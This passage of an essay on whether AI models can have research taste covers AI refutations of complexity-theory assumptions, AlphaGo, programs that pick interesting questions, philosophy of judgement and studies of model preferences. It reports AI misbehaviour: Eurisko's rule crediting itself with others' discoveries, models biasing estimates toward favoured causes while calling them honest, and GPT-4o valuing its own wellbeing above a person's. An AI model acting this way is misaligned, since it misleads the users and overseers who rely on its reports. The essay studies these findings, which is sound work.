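Ten tests should now yield about 0.9 good ideas, which makes the search worth the effort, even though each idea the group backs is still probably wrong and the group may never meet anyone who is sure of it.

Felin and Holweg would say that a causal theory provides such a sign, and the Wrights' list of three problems is a good example. A model could learn which signs have accompanied success, but to do so it would need records of the contrarians who failed, and people remember far fewer of them than of those who succeeded.

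The other way to make unlikely ideas worth backing is to make them easy to test. A group that could test 2,000 ideas should find about ten good ones, even with no indication beforehand of which they were. This matters for interpreting what happened in mathematics in 2026.

### Three favourite assumptions

Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that certain problems are hard and build theories on those assumptions. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, drafted a note about three such assumptions, called each of them "widely believed", and left it unpublished for two years. The note appeared in the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* on 1 November 2026, after AI had refuted all three assumptions.

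The most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to be satisfied. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's model found a method that takes, apart from a much smaller factor,

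$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ whatever $c$ is. OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

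The result matters for theory but not for practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the method still amounts to trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The other two assumptions concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Experts believed that no method could bring the exponents in the running times below 2 and 3. With the key idea from an Anthropic model, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams brought them down to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The first improvement refutes the assumption, although it saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

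Gasarch's old note is useful because it records the reasons for the consensus. For each assumption, he wrote that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, but added that this was not mathematical evidence, and he gave "just my opinion" as his remaining reason.

### Nine quarters

Matrix multiplication went against expectations in a different direction. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the standard way of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an exponent of 2 would let people multiply matrices almost as fast as they could write down the entries.

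In October OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25), and in November OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Ignoring constant factors, the method takes about 32 trillion operations for matrices with a million rows, compared with a million trillion for the standard method and one trillion for the method many experts had hoped for. Outside researchers have worked through OpenAI's method, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a version for human readers.

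Ordinary multiplication is the most telling case about taste. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible way to multiply two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n \log n$ steps. Quanta Magazine reports that they had a hunch that such a basic operation must have an elegant limit. Mathematicians found a method that fast in 2019, and in October 2026 OpenAI's model beat it by a tiny margin. The release also includes a faster Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as $n$ times $\log n$ to the power 0.9999999999999, which is not an elegant limit.

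The models weren't simply biased towards faster algorithms or against expert opinion. The matrix proof sets a limit that many experts thought didn't exist. In October OpenAI's model had also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and never doubted it, but Aaronson, her husband, says that many of her colleagues did.

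### What a model can do with a consensus

These results refute B1 if it means that a model can only restate what most of its sources say. Researchers considered the Exponential Time Hypothesis very probably true, and hundreds of papers relied on it. A language model asked about it in September 2026 would presumably have said, correctly, that most experts believed it. Other models that had learned from the same literature then proved it false. A field's papers contain techniques as well as opinions, and a model can use those techniques to show that a widely held opinion is wrong.

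A consensus can also persist because it discourages people from testing it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026) reports that a straightforward query to a chatbot settled a geometry conjecture that had been open for 80 years. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which makes the reputation somewhat self-fulfilling. He expects that more "hard" problems will prove to have easy solutions. In such cases mathematicians misjudged where effort would be productive, and a model that works on whatever problem it is given need not make the same mistake.

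Experts' forecasts about AI have had the same weakness that Felin and Holweg see in models. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that his dream of an AI that could fill in and verify his informal proofs was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves. He still thinks P versus NP, the field's most famous question, needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Felin and Holweg conceded in a footnote that future systems might copy the kinds of reasoning they describe.

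Wolf's argument holds up better. He predicted in his essay that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said he wouldn't count it as a paradigm shift. He thinks the hard part is asking the question, and in these cases people had already asked it. Researchers could even learn from the Exponential Time Hypothesis which unpopular claim to investigate and why it would matter, while Copernicus had no such guidance.

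The results also came from a field where ideas are unusually easy to test. OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of its problems, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes, but that is a good record when a failed attempt takes only a few hours of computing and a program can check a successful one. Not every result in the release had a computer-checked proof, and a sign error invalidated one of them, on the Hodge conjecture. A model that can try many ideas and keep what works doesn't need to tell good contrarian ideas from bad ones in advance. The research group can't work that way, because it has ten candidate experiments and only a month of computing time.

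The results also don't show what prediction can achieve by itself, because developers train models like these with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and often run them in elaborate setups. For one proof, *Scientific American* reports, the prompt included instructions to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, and Sutherland thought most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. The reinforcement learning may be what allowed the models to go against their sources.

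### A probability of one in ten thousand

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks learning from results is essential. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if it acted. He said the model has no goal because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is better or worse than another, so experience can't correct the model. Patel objected that developers already add goals through reinforcement learning, and that the resulting models solve very hard mathematical problems. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

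David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at the AI company DeepMind, and Sutton made a fuller case in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). In their version of the 1633 example, a system that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from people of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. Silver and Sutton argue that to improve on its teachers, a system has to make predictions, act on them and see what happens. They also distinguish human feedback that gives an opinion, such as a high score for a cake recipe someone has only read, from feedback that reports a result, such as how the cake tasted.

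Their best evidence comes from the game of Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, began with a network trained to predict strong players' moves. The network learned from 30 million positions in their games and predicted the next move correctly 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then had AlphaGo play against itself, and trained another network to estimate who would win from each position.

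In the second game against Lee, commentators at first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake. The network trained on human games put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, which was a good prediction of human play. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its search and its estimates of who would win favoured it, and the move turned out to be excellent.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without any human games. It started with random moves, played against itself and learned from who won. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. For comparison, DeepMind trained the same kind of network on human games. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, even though the network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

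Learning from wins and losses can correct errors that a whole field shares, which averaging expert judgements cannot do. Professional Go players had long regarded one early invasion of the corner as poor play. DeepMind's programs played it and won, and it became common among professionals.

This kind of feedback is much harder to get on research. If the research group ran one experiment a month, it would need about 400,000 years to finish as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games. Human work will therefore probably remain the starting point in most fields. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Silver and Sutton themselves use as an example, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated some 100 million more.

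### Who keeps score?

Wolf argues that the 37th move was not a breakthrough of the kind he has in mind, because the rules of Go determine who has won. He calls the move a straight-A student's answer to a question defined by those rules, and says the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go.

A research group has no such rules. If its members reward a model for higher benchmark scores, it will learn to favour candidate four, which repeats last year's experiment with more data. If they reward it for finding mistakes, it will favour candidate seven, the check on last year's result, but it may also recheck results that nobody has reason to doubt. They could reward it for saving them from wasted work, which is closer to what they want. But they might wait five years to find out how much work a check had saved, and would never see what would have happened without it.

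Silver and Sutton expect a network to learn the reward. If a user said they wanted to get fitter, the network might combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a score. If the user is unhappy with the outcome, the network changes how it combines them. This is a sensible way to catch a badly chosen reward before it does much harm. The system learns how to raise the score from feedback from the world, but what the score should measure still depends on the user's satisfaction.

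### Programs that looked for interesting questions

Researchers have been trying to automate this choice for 50 years. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described a program called AM that chose its own mathematical questions. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and deciding which deserved attention. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once divisors were among AM's concepts, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes, which have exactly two. AM also conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though it couldn't prove anything.

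AM then ran out of interesting things to do. Lenat decided that its rules suited sets and simple arithmetic, and that new concepts needed new rules. He and John Seely Brown later gave a less flattering explanation in "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work" (1984). AM invented concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that many of these changes happened to produce something meaningful.

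Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules of thumb, and it rated the worth of each one with a number. One new rule quickly rose almost to the top of the scale. Lenat found that whenever another rule led to a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko did much better when its score came from outside the program. In 1981 and 1982 it helped Lenat win a national war game tournament by designing strange fleets of spaceships and testing them in simulated battles, though Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit.

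*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) replaces the hand-written rules with a language model. In one of its tests, an agent in a simple game similar to Minecraft had to choose which tasks to practise. A common rule is to practise whatever one is getting better at. This avoids impossible tasks, but an agent following it can spend its time collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI uses the language model to predict which tasks would be interesting, given what the agent can already do. Agents that used these predictions learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that chose tasks at random or only by their own progress.

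This nearly reverses the division of labour that Sutton has in mind. The agent learns how to do things from experience, but it learns what is worth doing from a predictor of human text. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach because agents had kept exploiting earlier formulas meant to define interestingness.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues returned to AM's problem in "Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation" (2025). In their system, a language model writes small programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is. Another program uses each one's scores to decide which concepts to develop further, and the system keeps and modifies the scoring programs that lead to the best discoveries. The resulting programs worked better than hand-written ones in elementary number theory and finite fields. But the team judged discoveries against concepts that mathematicians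 already value, so the measure of success still depended on past human choices.

Language models don't yet reproduce those choices very closely. "A Matter of Interest", another paper from 2025, compared their ratings of mathematical problems with those of crowd workers and competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but most didn't reproduce the spread of people's ratings. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also only weakly matched people's reasons.

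Mathematics might offer a way to score concepts without asking anyone's opinion. Suppose a new definition takes ten lines to state and shortens each of 40 proofs by two lines. A program can count the 70 lines it saves overall. A system could learn to look for definitions like this, including ones no mathematician has thought of. The score depends on which theorems are counted, though, and a definition that saves nothing on those might save thousands of lines in proofs of theorems nobody has asked about yet.

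## Predicting what people value, and valuing it

Some critics argue that no amount of data or feedback would give a predictive model judgement, because judging what is worth doing requires caring about the outcome. A predictive model, they say, cares about nothing and so can only report other people's judgements. Both premises are doubtful. Advisers often judge well for clients whose goals they don't share, and experiments on chat assistants have found something like preferences, though these are less orderly than early results suggested and don't reliably make a model try harder.

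### Reckoning and judgement

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence "is that computers don't give a damn". He was explaining why the programs of the time couldn't understand stories. He thought a reader has to be able to care about things like guilt or folly to see the point of a story about them, and that only a being that cares who it is can care about such things.

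Haugeland later made a similar claim about science in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), arguing that scientists can find out how things are only because they refuse to tolerate results that their theories rule out. They repeat the measurement, look for a fault in the equipment and, if nothing else works, give up the theory. Somebody who didn't mind the conflict would record both results and not investigate. This is why his remark matters for candidate seven, the check on last year's result, which the group had only because something odd in the logs bothered one of its members.

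Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves "judgement" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone who judges holds her beliefs answerable to the world and cares if they are false. Smith thought no AI system of his day did this, including those that learn from data. Because his definition requires commitment, a model without it would only be reckoning, even if it always picked the best experiment. The definition is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect models to pick badly.

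A much older source for the argument is David Hume's claim that reason can find the means to an end but can't set the end. Later philosophers explained the difference between beliefs and desires with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. On the Humean view, beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's, and no number of beliefs amounts to a desire.

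Pretraining treats a model's probabilities like a detective's list of what a shopper buys. When a text doesn't continue as predicted, the training software corrects the model, as the detective would correct the list. But somebody could also use that list to shop, and software does more or less this when it picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the probabilities to get higher scores, whether or not anybody would have written the result. So the Humean view supports Sutton's claim that a language model has no goal, but only for a model that just predicts.

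McDowell rejects Hume's division. He thinks that a kind person who clearly sees that somebody needs help doesn't need a separate desire to motivate them to help. If he is right, a model that understood what is worth doing as well as a good judge does would already care about it.

### Advice for people who follow other rules

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described an orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religion's law well and asks for advice from a Catholic friend who is an expert in rabbinical law. The friend can correctly say what the man should do, although he doesn't think anyone has a reason to follow that law. In the same way, the consultant who cares only about her fee could rank the research group's ten experiments by the group's goals without sharing those goals.

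Caring about the client's aims might still make someone a better adviser. The consultant may not bother to open the logs, but the group could pay her to do it, and an assistant will read them if asked. Caring is harder to replace when the client's aims don't settle a question. For example, the group may never have considered how much a possible error matters compared with a more precise measurement. Someone who shares its concerns can ask herself what she would regret, while other advisers have to extrapolate from the group's past choices, which are usually consistent with many answers.

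An adviser also needs a consistent picture of what the client wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models have one. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay 50 dollars for a chair and 30 for a lamp. It should then estimate that the person would swap the chair for the lamp and 20 dollars. The team measured how far models' answers to questions like these departed from the best-fitting consistent set of values, and concluded that no single set could faithfully summarise them. People's answers aren't perfectly consistent either. But software that chooses on someone's behalf often fits one set of values to a model's answers, so its choice could depend on which questions it asked the model.

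### Taking someone's word for beauty

Some kinds of judgement may have to be made without relying on advice. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes a young poet whom neither the public nor his friends can talk out of his conviction that his poem is beautiful. Kant thinks he is right not to give in. The poet may change his mind once practice has sharpened his taste, but he has to do so through his own judgement. The philosopher Richard Wollheim's similar "acquaintance principle" holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and that one person can't pass them on to another, except within narrow limits. If judging research is like judging poems, a model that has learned what researchers admire has only second-hand evidence of what is good, which isn't enough to judge research for itself.

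Many philosophers think the principle is too strong. People choose films on a friend's recommendation, and they seem to learn something from it. Aaron Meskin (2004) suggests that people distrust testimony about art mainly because so much of it is unreliable. Robert Hopkins (2011) separates two reasons for pessimism about such testimony. It might fail to give a listener knowledge, or it might give her knowledge that some further rule forbids her to use. C. Thi Nguyen (2020) explains such a rule by proposing that people value working out for themselves what is good about a work. Similarly, someone who looks up the answers to a crossword fills it in correctly but misses the purpose of doing it.

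None of this stops a model from choosing experiments. The research group wants to use its month well and can take good advice from anyone. Nguyen's explanation applies better to people who do mathematics partly because they enjoy deciding what is beautiful. The acquaintance principle would also rule out too much, since nobody has first-hand experience of an experiment that hasn't happened, yet committees routinely judge proposals. And although a model can't taste wine, it can process the full text of a proof or a poem, so its evidence isn't always hearsay. Whether this amounts to experiencing the poem is a separate question.

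### Learning to love music

People have to come to care about the things they later judge well, and the philosopher Agnes Callard examines how they do so in *Aspiration* (2018). Her example is a student who takes a class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet act from a love of music, so she may need a grade or a treat to get her through a symphony. Unlike a classmate who only wants an easy grade, she thinks the music has a value she can't yet hear properly. If she falls asleep, she sees it as her own failure, not the composer's. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic" because they anticipate a value the person doesn't yet fully grasp.

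A predictive model also begins by producing the behaviour of people who value things, without valuing them. This could be the start of the same process, but it clearly lacks one element of Callard's account, the learner's direction of her own efforts. The music student looks for the next concert because she senses that there is more to hear. In pretraining, developers choose the texts, and training applies the same loss to a tribute to Schubert as to a parking notice. Nothing in the procedure favours coming to love the music over describing it as its admirers do.

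People acquire some of their values without aspiring to them. Small children copy their parents and respond to praise long before they have any idea who they want to become. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things. Training an assistant is more like this kind of upbringing than like the aspiration of Callard's student, because somebody else has picked the values. Such training seems to work to some extent. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, examples of ethical advice changed what a model did in quite different situations, though Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often have only narrow effects.

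Coming to love music changes how a student acts as well as how she talks. Her choices become consistent with one another, she makes an effort for the sake of music, and she turns to it in her free time. Researchers have looked for counterparts of all three behaviors in language models.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the team put each pair in both orders. It then gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ that came as close as possible to reproducing the choices:

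$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. If $x$ is one point better than $y$ and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which the team tentatively attributes to overlap in the models' pretraining data. If so, learning to predict human text also shapes what models prefer.

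Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AIs "in a meaningful sense".

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives on a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to lean one way or the other. It again ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. The ranking may be an artefact of forcing an answer, or GPT-4o may have a preference that it denies, since developers train assistants to say that all lives matter equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that the same model might deny its preference if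 asked outright. The neutral answers show that the ranking depends on the format, but they don't show which format is more revealing.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a more thorough test. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a new bicycle should still prefer Rome if the hotel gets better. The team wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study, from least to most attractive. A model then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. It should never have chosen a more attractive version of an outcome less often than a less attractive one.

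On average, the full order held in only 59.5 per cent of cases, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two versions directly, they got the order right 97 per cent of the time. The full-order test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 92 per cent of the time, independently, would score about 60 per cent. Most of the curves rose overall. I would call this a rough sense of better and worse with frequent lapses, far from random but well short of what "value system" suggests.

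Model size didn't help much. GPT-5.4 Mini kept the order more often than the larger GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent and Mini's from 54.1 to 74.3, but lowered GLM-4.5's.

The base version of GLM-4.5, the only base model in the test and so the only one close to a pure predictor, scored lowest. It kept the full order in 10.1 per cent of cases, compared with 79.5 per cent for the assistant version without reasoning. Its choices still tended to favour the more attractive versions, with a statistically reliable upward trend in 87 per cent of cases. So prediction may give a model a crude sense of what people find better, which later training makes more consistent. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the team scored the base model by its probabilities instead of its answers.

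### A prize worth a thousand lives

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might have no effect on how hard a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models in much the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The resulting utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing which outcome had been promised.

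| What the prompt added | What Zhou and Ackerman compared it with | How often judges preferred the entry |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked highly | A prize it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| A prize that would do harm | No prize | 40.5% |

Offering the models prizes they preferred made no detectable difference to their work, even when the prizes included saving a thousand lives. A plea to do well improved their work considerably, so they were capable of better. A human volunteer who said she preferred saving the lives, and could have written a better essay, would surely have tried to write one.

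Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't work as desires do. The result for harmful prizes complicates that a little, since the models wrote worse for causes that developers train them to avoid. That might reflect trained reluctance rather than concern about the harm, though much of human conscience could also be trained reluctance. The team also didn't test the most advanced models.

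### Counting the spots on giraffes

There is also good evidence that models' preferences affect what they tell people. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for accurate estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet. If the estimate came out above a threshold, a donation would go to a good cause, and otherwise it would go to a bad one. In another version the user swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. With $p$ for the share that landed there, the team measured

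$$\text{bias} = 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so around 90 per cent of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58 per cent of its estimates favouring the good cause.

In one run, the money would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer below 40 million. In its reasoning, the model started at 54 million and moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

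Betley and colleagues partly infer the models' values from the bias, so explaining the bias by those values is slightly circular. Another of their experiments avoids this. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and later, in separate conversations, to pick randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 more often picked the activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82. When it could look up the exact time and use the digits to choose, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. Giving it a coin-flipping tool reduced the correlation to 0.14.

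These results count against the claim that models can only report what others judge, because the user wanted a neutral number or a random choice and got something else. They also matter for advice, since a research group that asks a model how likely last year's result is to be wrong may get an estimate that leans towards whatever the model favours. The group could check for this by asking again with the stakes reversed, as the team did.

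It isn't obvious why preferences should alter estimates but not the quality of essays. One possible reason is that changing a number is easier than writing well. Another is that a good cause and a bad one differ more than most of the prizes Zhou and Ackerman offered. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues did find an effect on effort. They asked models to send money with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose the recipient, even compared with being assigned the recipients they chose. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked ninth of 15 conditions by number of attempts.

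### Ten rounds with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave models no task and told them they could do what they wanted. Each agent kept a memory between rounds and could send messages to a human operator. Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten rounds per run.

Seven of the 18 runs turned into projects. In one, OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, devised an algorithm in which simulated ants mark paths to avoid, wrote a program to test it, and then looked for bugs in the program, which it had no way to run. In four runs, agents experimented on themselves. One wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next round. The remaining seven runs were philosophical, mostly about the agent's own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time.

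The consistency is striking, but the agents did have some direction. Their instructions described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. Szeider also used settings that make a model's output less varied, which makes the similarity between the three runs less surprising. He thinks the patterns most likely reflect training data and doesn't claim that they show self-awareness.

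A value that comes from training can still count as a value, since people's values come from somewhere too. A better reason for doubt is that ten rounds are too few to show whether an agent would stick with anything. The student who loves music goes to concerts even when it is inconvenient, but o3 wasn't tested in this way, because nobody interrupted it or offered it something easier to do than debugging its ants.

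The claim that models care about nothing is therefore too simple for current assistants. They have preferences that influence their answers, sometimes against the user's wishes. But none of these experiments tests whether a model refuses to let a suspicious result stand, which is what Haugeland had in mind. Researchers could hide an anomaly in a set of logs, reward a model for finishing on time, and see whether it goes back to check. A model that did so reliably, in fields unlike those it was trained on, would meet the practical part of his demand, whether or not it feels anything.

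### Whose decision is it?

Braverman has a different reason for thinking that a machine can't decide what matters to mathematicians, one that doesn't depend on how machines work internally. He points out that all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value people assign to them. If someone invented alchemy and gold lost its value, nobody would accuse the appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. Mathematicians may likewise change what they reward now that proofs are easy to produce. In his view, people set the standard for what matters and aren't competing with machines to decide it.

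Being likely to get an answer right (competence) is different from being entitled to give it (standing). A month before an election, a pollster might predict a woman's vote better than she could herself, but the pollster would still have no right to cast it.

If Braverman is right, no test of research taste could show that a model should decide what mathematicians care about. Even if a model predicted their verdict perfectly, they would still have to make the decision. Most people can't make it for them either. OpenAI could choose which 4,000 problems to give its model, and a rich donor could pay for solutions to 4,000 others, but neither could make mathematicians find the answers important. Braverman also thinks a community is a credible reference point only while plenty of its members are active, so mathematicians would lose their standing to decide if too few of them kept doing mathematics.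 His argument doesn't cover questions of fact, such as how likely candidate seven is to uncover an error, because the answers don't depend on who is entitled to give them.

People can also hand over some decisions. A mathematical society could let a model choose the problems for its annual prize, and the model's choices would then count as the society's. The society can't hand over its members' interest in the problems, but that interest isn't quite a decision, just as Callard's student can't simply decide to love the concert she decides to attend.

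The most serious difficulty for Braverman is his own account of expertise. He writes that years of learning mathematics gave mathematicians the judgement they now need to decide what the field is for. If trained judgement leads to better decisions, then some decisions about what matters are better than others, and a model might be better at recognising them. Mathematicians who always followed a better judge's advice would hold the right to decide only formally. If no decision is better than any other, the training is irrelevant and a simple vote would be enough. Either way, the right to decide looks less valuable than he suggests.

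Braverman has a reasonable answer, because he thinks the value of mathematics lies in people's engagement with it, not in the output. Training then matters because it lets people engage more deeply, and like exercise, nobody else can do it for them. People who have accepted every suggestion from a model can also still refuse one. I find this convincing for mathematics as a pursuit, but it gives mathematicians no reason to ignore good advice about where to look. It also makes honest advice more important. If a model quietly steers people towards problems it rates highly, their later enthusiasm is partly a result of that steering, so it is no longer an independent check on the model's judgement.

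Whether it is enough for a model to predict which problems people will value depends on what the mathematics is for. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) list four functions of mathematics: discovering truths, contributing to human culture, providing tools and developing people's minds. They expect society to need mathematicians to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI does most of the research, but they concede that AI "may eventually become better than us at this too". They call only the cultural function "irreducibly human". On this division, an engineer who needs a theorem to build something should take the best choice of problem even if it comes from a model, but people who hold a seminar because they want to understand something have to find the problem interesting themselves, whoever or whatever suggested it.
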